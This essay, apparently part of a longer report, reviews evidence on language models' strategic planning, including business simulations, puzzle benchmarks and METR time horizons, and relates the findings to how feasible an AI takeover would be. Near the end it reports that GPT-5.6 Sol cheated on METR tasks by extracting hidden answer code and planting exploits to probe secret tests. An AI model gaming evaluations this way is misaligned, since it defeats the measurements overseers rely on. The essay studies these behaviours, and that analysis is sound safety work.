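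Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has made a broader comparison. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch drew one line through the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another through the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts nearly five points higher and rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line.

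This is good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but weak evidence about planning, since the whole increase could have come from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers during training. Models with similar scores on the index can also differ greatly in planning ability. GPT-4.1 has 137.5 points and R1 has 139.7, or 142 in its updated version of May 2025. That gap is small on this scale, yet R1 solved 157 of the 360 competition tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. If reasoning training improved planning only by raising general ability, their results should have been much closer.

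## The view that models carry out tasks well but steer poorly

A planning benchmark gives a model a goal and a full set of rules, and the problem stays the same while the model plans. People who run companies rarely have a full set of rules, and they have to work out which problems matter while customers and competitors keep changing what they do. Some researchers think that working out which problems matter is a separate ability from solving a fully specified problem, and that language models are much worse at it.

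Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) argue for this view in *CEO-BENCH*, using a test in which a model runs a simulated company. They point out that the usual tests of AI agents, such as fixing a bug in a program, are short, with a clear goal and quick feedback. Doing such a task well is execution. Steering means deciding what to aim for over a long period and changing course as evidence comes in, often late. On the project's website, they illustrate steering with Apple in 1997, when the company was 90 days from bankruptcy and Steve Jobs cut its range to four kinds of computer. Apple's engineers could presumably have kept making the other products well, but that would not have saved the company.

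Management researchers have long drawn this distinction, and Chen and colleagues cite some of their work. In 1991 James March contrasted exploitation, in which an organisation gets better at what it already does, with exploration, in which it tries things that may not work. He argued that organisations tend to explore too little because exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably. In 1997 David Teece and colleagues argued that firms in fast-changing markets depend on being able to rebuild their skills, which is different from having any particular skill. These researchers studied firms, so the claim that language models execute better than they steer needs its own evidence.

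If models carry out tasks well but steer poorly, then success on long software tasks is weak evidence that a model could run a company or a campaign. The research organisation METR measures the length of such tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model might even be excellent at every job a takeover involves and still choose the wrong jobs to do.

### A company to run for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, a model runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model has 500 simulated days to run it. The score is the cash left at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. In each simulated week, the model can take any number of actions with 34 tools, which cover prices, advertising, product development, customer support and negotiations with large clients. The model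 acts by writing Python programs and can query a database of 19 tables.

The simulator has 26 groups of customers and creates each customer separately, with hidden preferences. A customer has a maximum price, and the more she pays, the more quality she expects. When her bill comes due, she compares the plans on offer:

surplus = quality she perceives − quality she expects at that price

The customer takes the plan with the largest surplus, and cancels if no plan is good enough for its price. The model never sees these numbers and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

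Occasionally a competitor improves its product, and all customers then expect more. The increase is the larger of a random jump and a varying share, between 20% and 50%, of the general improvements that NovaMind has made and competitors have not yet copied. If NovaMind has 10 points of uncopied improvements and the share is 30%, customers will expect at least 3 points more from then on. Competitors find it harder to copy improvements made for one group of customers, so spending on a particular group gives NovaMind a longer lead.

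Many costs arrive before the benefits. Research projects finish at unpredictable times and produce unpredictable gains, and unhappy customers may not leave until their next bill. The model also has to manage its own memory, because at the start of each simulated week the harness clears everything except the instructions and a file of notes that the model writes.

CEO-Bench therefore tests strategic planning in the full sense, although its competitors respond by formula and do not plan.

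### The results of July 2026

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows the five best models and a fixed rule that uses no language model.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs, of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
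| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Three models, including Kimi K2.6, never went bankrupt, but all three lost most of their money. Four others went bankrupt in every run, and Grok 4.20 never got past day 59.

Listing only each model's best run makes erratic models look better than they usually perform. Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average, counting a bankruptcy as zero, is only $3.8 million. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run but finished it with $33,000.

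The best models did some things that look like real strategic planning. Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, because it was paying for advertising and development that would bring in money only later. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its final balance under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. It spent 88% of its development money on particular groups of customers, where competitors are slower to catch up, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weaker models did. (Chen and colleagues offer a further measure of planning, how often the word "if" appears in a model's notes. That is poor evidence, since a model can write down contingencies and then ignore them.)

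Opus 4.7 behaved much as March would have predicted. It responded to trouble by cutting spending and waiting, and its best run ended with $71,000. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, built up some cash and then became passive, and by the middle of the run it had no customers left. Sol had none by day 420. The score counts only cash on the last day, so customers who remain at the end add nothing to it. Running down a company that is about to close therefore makes sense, but Opus 4.8 lost its customers far too early for that to be a good explanation.

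Newer models might do better. Claude Opus 5 came out just after these results, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, so Chen and colleagues tested none of them.

### Why the fixed rule did better

Under the fixed rule, NovaMind sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes its prices. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for one group of customers, $200 on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 on advertising to that group. It stops this spending whenever cash falls to $100,000. Computing capacity and customer support grow with the business. The company does no market research and does not negotiate with large clients.

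Chen and colleagues found these settings by trying 24 combinations in the simulator and keeping the best one. The combinations and the models all ran on the same seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random events. The rule's score is therefore the best of 24 attempts at one market, while each model had three attempts at that market and could carry nothing over from one to the next.

The rule also used information that the models lacked. Each group of customers responds differently to each advertising channel, and a model can learn which channel works best only by buying advertisements and studying who signs up. The rule's designers took the best channel from the simulator's table.

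The rule's success shows that a steady plan can do well in this market if the planner already knows where to spend. It does not show that a simple program steers better than Fable 5, because the rule hardly steers at all. The result also suggests that the models struggled partly because they had to learn where to spend while every experiment cost money. Chen and colleagues count this learning as part of steering, but they could separate it from the rest by letting a model read its notes from earlier runs before starting a new one. They could also choose the rule on some seeds and test it on others to see how much of its success was luck.

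Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, far more than even Fable 5 achieved. The estimate assumes that NovaMind wins customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept and keeps every one of them. That gives $4.5 billion, which they multiply by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost deals and unhappy customers. The plan starts research projects costing $9.2 million on the first day, when the company has $1 million. Chen and colleagues call the result a rough estimate of headroom and do not claim that anyone could carry out the plan. The fixed rule is a much more useful yardstick because it was run in the simulator.

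### How much the results depend on the set-up

A month earlier, though, three models had beaten the rule. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported the first version of the results, in which Fable 5 made $47.2 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. Opus 4.8 handled some requests that Fable 5 refused, so the $47.2 million is not Fable 5's result alone. In the July version, the three models made $12.6 million, $2.4 million and $33,000, respectively.

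The July paper does not explain the change. The rule scored $15.76 million both times, so the parts of the simulator that it uses probably stayed the same. But the rule does not use negotiation, market research or social media, so those parts could have changed without affecting its score. The harness or the instructions could also have changed. Chance may account for some of the difference too, since Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in two others on the same seed. With only three runs per model, a claim that models score below or above the rule is weakly supported. The finding that most models lose money is better supported, because it appears in both versions.

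The harness also affects how well models do. Chen and colleagues reran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' instructions were written for software work, which may discourage a model from exploring the business. If so, some of what looks like poor steering results from models following instructions meant for a different job.

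To find out whether the test is hard because it is long, they also shortened it to 50 days and told the models to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above $1 million, and they conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal. (The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did make a profit in the June version.) That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a new company with no customers has to spend before it earns, and 50 days leaves room for only one or two monthly bills. Fable 5 was well below its starting cash on day 30 of its most successful run, so a loss at day 50 may be consistent with good long-term management. A shorter test would better show whether length is the difficulty if it began with a company that already had customers.

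In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 against weaker competitors and then with no competitors. The task was generally easier with weaker competitors and much easier with none. Since the number of days stayed the same, a large part of the difficulty seems to come from a world that keeps changing, though the experiment tested only one model, which is not among the best.

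### A vending machine for a year

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a simpler business but includes more dishonest people. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices, keeps the machine stocked and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs. The model has no competitors in this version, but Andon Labs also has a competitive version. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

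The business does not need the patient investment that CEO-Bench requires, because a model that has found decent suppliers and products that sell can make money steadily by restocking. Chen and colleagues also object that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,182, about twice the roughly $5,700 that Fable 5 had made. (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to the competitive version, but TechFeed reports a separate, lower balance for Opus 5 there.) Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, so Opus 5 made about 18% of that. Andon Labs calculated the estimate from what a good strategy should earn per day, not from people playing. Experienced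 shopkeepers might do better or much worse, and testing a few would make the benchmark much easier to interpret.

### Models that lead one test and trail in the other

If the two tests measure one general ability to steer, roughly the same models should do well on both. The results up to mid-2026 look very different. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by one of Andon Labs' founders, gives a ranking from before Opus 5 took the lead:

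| Model | Place on Vending-Bench 2 | Best run on CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | first | $71,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | second | $54,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | third | $33,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | below Opus 4.7 | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below Opus 4.7 | $2.4 million |

The three leaders on Vending-Bench 2 all lost more than 90% of their money in CEO-Bench, even in their best runs. Opus 4.7 ranks above its successor, Opus 4.8, on Vending-Bench 2 but below it on CEO-Bench. The CEO-Bench ranking uses best runs, and each of these two models went bankrupt once in three attempts. However, Opus 4.8's best result is 34 times as large as Opus 4.7's, and Opus 4.8 was also well ahead in June.

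Opus 4.8's result surprised Andon Labs, which investigated it in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It found that the model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". The model also accepted prices roughly twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left the vending machine mostly empty. Yet it rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run, and kept separate notes called endgame_plan and ENDGAME_PLAN. The model had plans but neglected ordinary tasks, which is closer to a failure of execution than of planning.

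Too much reasoning caused part of the trouble. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, which filled its context window faster. The harness therefore summarised the history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs thinks the model lost useful details each time. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. CEO-Bench's harness clears every model's history each simulated week, so long reasoning may do less damage there.

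Petersson has another explanation. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a part of Opus 4.7's training that taught business skills and how to deal with hostile agents, because that part had contributed to misbehaviour. This fits the failures, since one would expect such training to improve bargaining and fraud detection. It would also explain why Opus 4.8 suffered less in CEO-Bench, which puts more weight on analysing data and has no dishonest suppliers. But no one has trained the same model with and without the business component, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

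If Petersson is right, the weakness on Vending-Bench 2 comes partly from what developers choose to train, and further training could reduce it. The reversed rankings are also evidence against treating steering as a single ability that models either have or lack. Running a business takes several skills, some of them much like execution, such as writing a program to find out which customers are leaving.

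### Real shops

Andon Labs has also let models run real businesses, and in 2025 its agents were operating vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described almost exactly the pattern that Chen and colleagues later claimed to find. The agents used their tools effectively and handled small tasks well, but had trouble with long-term planning and judgement. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent offered customers credit at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them at a very high interest rate.

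By 2026 the company had moved on to a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The shop and café agents identified a need for human staff, advertised the jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired some of them. The results were still poor. Petersson says the café lost 6,000 (he does not give the currency) in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, which once agreed to a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but the two periods are hard to compare because newspaper coverage had brought unusual demand at the opening, before the switch. The radio stations tended to spend money as soon as it came in, often on new songs.

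One mistake at the café shows how hidden information can mislead even a model that is good at analysing data. Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. The model concluded from the sales records that the hours were ideal, because the café had no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at any other time. Opening early for a week would have given the model useful evidence at little cost.

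These are single cases, and nobody can rerun the same café a hundred times to measure how often a model goes wrong. But they give some idea of the pace of change. Petersson recalls that the vending machines went badly at first and became workable about six months later, and Andon Labs took on the café because the machines had become too easy.

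## Whether plans fail as they grow longer and more constrained

Poor judgement may not be the only reason the simulated companies and the real café went wrong over many weeks. A model that almost always gets the next step right will still make mistakes if it takes enough steps. If a single mistake can ruin a plan, long plans will fail however good the strategy is. That would be a serious obstacle to a takeover, which would presumably require thousands of steps.

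### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and one failure ruins the whole plan. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to a given level s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps with an 80% chance of success | Steps with a 50% chance | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
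|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

LeCun used this argument against language models in 2023, with tokens in place of steps. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts it, a text of 100 tokens has only about a 37% chance of being entirely correct if the error rate is 1% per token. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete plans ten times as long.

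The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning models correct some mistakes, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that only a few "key" tokens carry much risk. If a text of 10,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are practically safe, the text has an 82% chance of being right. The argument extends to longer texts only if the number of key tokens grows much more slowly than the text. That may be true of an essay, but it seems less likely for a plan in which every stage brings new decisions.

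Results on real software work don't fit the simple formula either. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a skilled human. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found a larger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with the 80% tasks only a quarter to a sixth as long.

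Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others, models will tend to fail the hard ones early, and the remaining ones will look safer even if the risk within each task never changes. Researchers would have to run the same tasks many times to tell the two explanations apart.

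### A million steps without a mistake

With external error correction, performance can far exceed what the formula predicts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

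The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the position that would follow. They repeated the question until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They also threw away answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.

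If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and k is the lead that an answer needs, the chance that voting picks the right answer is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting produces an error about once in a billion steps. This gives the system a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle, which the model would have almost no chance of finishing without voting. The system did finish it without an error.

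Voting helps only if the model makes different mistakes each time. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full puzzle a few steps caused repeated trouble, and one took 18 rounds of voting. A mistaken belief about what customers want would probably turn up in most of the votes, so voting would do little to help a model run a company. The result also shows only that a model can carry out a very long plan, not that it can find one, because people supplied the strategy.

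### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had used the same puzzle to argue that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including DeepSeek's R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger. These were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

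The researchers compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which has the same underlying model but no long chain of thought, and Claude with and without its thinking mode. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and all versions scored close to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

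The reasoning models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens once the puzzles became too hard, although they were well below their token limit. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when the prompt gave the complete method and they only had to follow it.

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen (2025), who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for failing unsolvable puzzles. Apple dropped those cases from its revised paper but maintains that the models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

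Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid writing a very long answer. But he estimated that 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and the models failed with far fewer disks. At eight disks, which take 255 moves, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that was only cutting its answer short would have stopped without making an illegal move.

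When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, several models almost always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models had the method, but they may not have worked it out themselves, since many textbooks include such programs. Apple's own test also suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of a method, because they still failed when the prompt supplied one.

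Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. Gemini still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together had trouble from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Gemini did much better on River Crossing once the test included only solvable puzzles.

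### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

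The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the run went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. The researchers suspected that earlier mistakes made new ones more likely, so they replaced some of a model's past answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long, correct history, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This makes some sense because the models are trained to continue text, and a list full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

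Reasoning models seem to avoid this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning training may not be the only cause, because the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and removing the history also helped models that did not reason. The experiment tested only one family of reasoning models.

It also tested mistakes in earlier answers rather than mistakes within one chain of thought. The evidence on the latter is less encouraging. In Apple's puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fixed on an early wrong solution and wasted its remaining tokens on it. *SokoBench* found that reasoning models repeated the same action or thought until they reached their token limit.

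Reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek's V3 could add no more than six numbers when it answered directly, while R1 could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. Addition is more forgiving than most plans because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches.

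In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that models fail at long, repetitive tasks because small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that selects which earlier tokens to use. Once these errors pass a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers matched the accuracy of R1 and two Gemini models on various tasks, with some exceptions. If they are right, accumulated small errors can cause a sudden collapse on long puzzles without a separate failure of reasoning.

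### Sokoban corridors and sliding tiles

The one-box corridors in *SokoBench* look at first like a pure case of failure through length, and the researchers saw the decline beyond about 25 moves as a sign of a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". (Their account of the methods names GPT-5, but their results name the smaller GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini is the model they ran, the contrast with GPT-5's long elevator plan is less puzzling.)

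Their own test with planning tools undermines that conclusion. If the difficulty had been choosing moves, giving that job to a classical planner should have solved nearly every puzzle, but it brought only modest gains. In 320 attempts, GPT-5-mini wrote PDDL with faulty syntax only seven times. More often it described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner, which could not correct the description, solved the wrong puzzle. The model did worse on vertical corridors, which are drawn with one square per line. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the models miscount the squares.

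The 8-puzzle is a better test of choosing moves. Eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board with one gap, and the player slides them until they are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves, but the player often has to move a tile out of its correct place to let another through. *SokoBench* summarises a 2025 study by Charles Schepanowski and Charles Ling in which language models consistently failed to solve the puzzle without outside tools. The models either lost track of the board and made impossible moves, or misjudged their progress and went round in circles or stopped too soon.

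### Many constraints at once

A plan can also fail because it has to satisfy many conditions at once. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning multi-day trips and filling shopping baskets. The models had to look up the facts themselves, with up to 400 tool calls per task. A trip has to respect opening hours, travel times, ticket availability and a budget, so changing one booking can disrupt several others. In the shopping tasks, a more expensive product may lower the total by qualifying the basket for a coupon.

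GPT-5.2 did best of the models tested. Its trip plans scored an average of 85.8 out of 100 with partial credit for the conditions they met, but only 35.0% were fully correct. Across both kinds of task, 44.6% of its plans were fully correct, compared with 4.5% without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 gained much less from reasoning, going from 26.3% to 33.9%.

Zhang and colleagues see the gap between 85.8 and 35.0 as a sign that models struggle to fit correct parts into a coherent whole. But the arithmetic of compounding error would produce such a gap anyway, with conditions in place of steps. The researchers check each trip in eight general areas, such as timing and cost, and then check whether it meets all of the user's personal requests. The table shows how many trips would be fully correct if a model passed the eight areas at its average rate and every check were independent:

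| Model, with reasoning | Average pass rate in the eight areas | Trips meeting all personal requests | Fully correct trips expected if checks were independent | Fully correct trips observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |

All three models did better than this calculation predicts, probably because their mistakes cluster in the harder trips. The low share of perfect trips therefore doesn't prove that the models are especially weak at combining the parts, although conflicts between the parts may be one reason they fail individual checks.

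The error analysis is more direct evidence of such a weakness. Models skipped needed lookups, missed conditions the user had not mentioned, such as a flight with few seats left, and often failed to check the whole plan and revise earlier choices.

### Routines and dead ends

Length alone is unlikely to explain these failures, since GPT-5 managed an elevator plan of more than a thousand steps. Length and choice may cause different kinds of failure. In a repetitive plan, the next step is clear and the model only has to avoid slips. Other plans require it to try an option, recognize that it won't reach the goal, and return to an earlier point.

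The retest of River Crossing gives the best evidence on this question because it varies both plan length and constraint within one puzzle. With a boat that holds four, one actor and their agent can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. This works for any number of pairs, since no actor is ever separated from their own agent. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved this version with 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. With a boat that holds three, two pairs no longer fit, so the planner has to split pairs up and can easily leave an actor with someone else's agent while their own is absent. Gemini did worst with five pairs and this smaller boat, although the solution is far shorter.

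Familiarity could explain part of the difference. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that is also tightly constrained but famous. Shojaee and colleagues likewise suspect that their models did badly at River Crossing because they had rarely seen larger versions of it in training. Even so, two results fit the same division. In the competition, models beat the planners mostly in domains that a simple routine can solve, and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty finding the shortest plan when it had to switch back and forth between towers of blocks.

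Repetitive plans still fail when a model makes too many slips, as the reasoning models of early 2025 did with eight disks. But newer models slip less, and voting or a verifier can catch many of the remaining slips. Dead ends are harder to fix from outside the model, because someone has to recognise that a legal move was a bad choice. Models seem to be improving here too, since the share of fully correct trip plans rose from 18.9% for GPT-5 to 35.0% for GPT-5.2. Few routines work at any size in a contest with people who respond, so the trips and the tight river crossings are probably a better guide to strategic planning than the elevator is.

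A cleaner test would use newly invented puzzles and vary solution length and the number of dead ends separately. If the newest models failed mainly on long puzzles with few dead ends, this explanation would be wrong.

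## How long agents can pursue a goal, and how they cope with unfamiliar settings

An agent repairing a large program has to keep acting for hours and discover much of what it needs to know along the way, whereas a model solving a river-crossing puzzle only has to write out the moves. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much of this longer work a model can manage, expressed as the time skilled humans take to do the same tasks. It mostly leaves out how well a model copes with unfamiliar settings. Games with unfamiliar rules test this ability, because knowing a lot about programming helps little in them.

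### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a set of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays experienced professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a predicted chance of success for a task of any length. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so it can take this form:

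P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. A model with h = 12 hours and, for simplicity, b = 1 has an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task, a 20% chance on a 48-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes.

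The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The objection is fair, but the failures are concentrated in some tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on the model for those, but an agent in a new situation usually can't tell in advance.

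METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can plan on its own for 16 hours. Suppose an engineer needs 16 hours to repair a program she has never seen, spending ten reading the code and looking up how its libraries work, and six trying out fixes. A model that already knows the libraries could finish in an hour or two, running the tests after every change and never thinking more than a few steps ahead. METR would still count this as success on a 16-hour task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write the code in one go.

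### From four minutes to a working week

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the first four values in this table:

| Model | 50% horizon, in skilled-human working time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours |
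| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that restrains extreme curves. This lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was made after the correction but is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the number literally. METR has few very long tasks, and it had to estimate the human time for many of them. In the version of the test METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. Even so, Cotra concluded that she had been too cautious in January, when she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year.

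By the time METR added Mythos Preview, it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed another problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

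| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. The first is the most sensible for judging whether Sol can write the software. But exploiting a flaw in the test is also a way of reaching a goal, so the first value may understate how well Sol can pursue goals.

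In November 2026 METR brought out a new edition, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. (He also writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original paper gave seven months for the period since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024.)

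The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, and they rose by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts.

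However, equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 and o1 have time horizons near the two ends of that 2-to-30-minute range, so the tenfold rise between them probably overstates the improvement, including any early gain from reasoning training. The rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 is more impressive.

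### What the tasks ask of a planner

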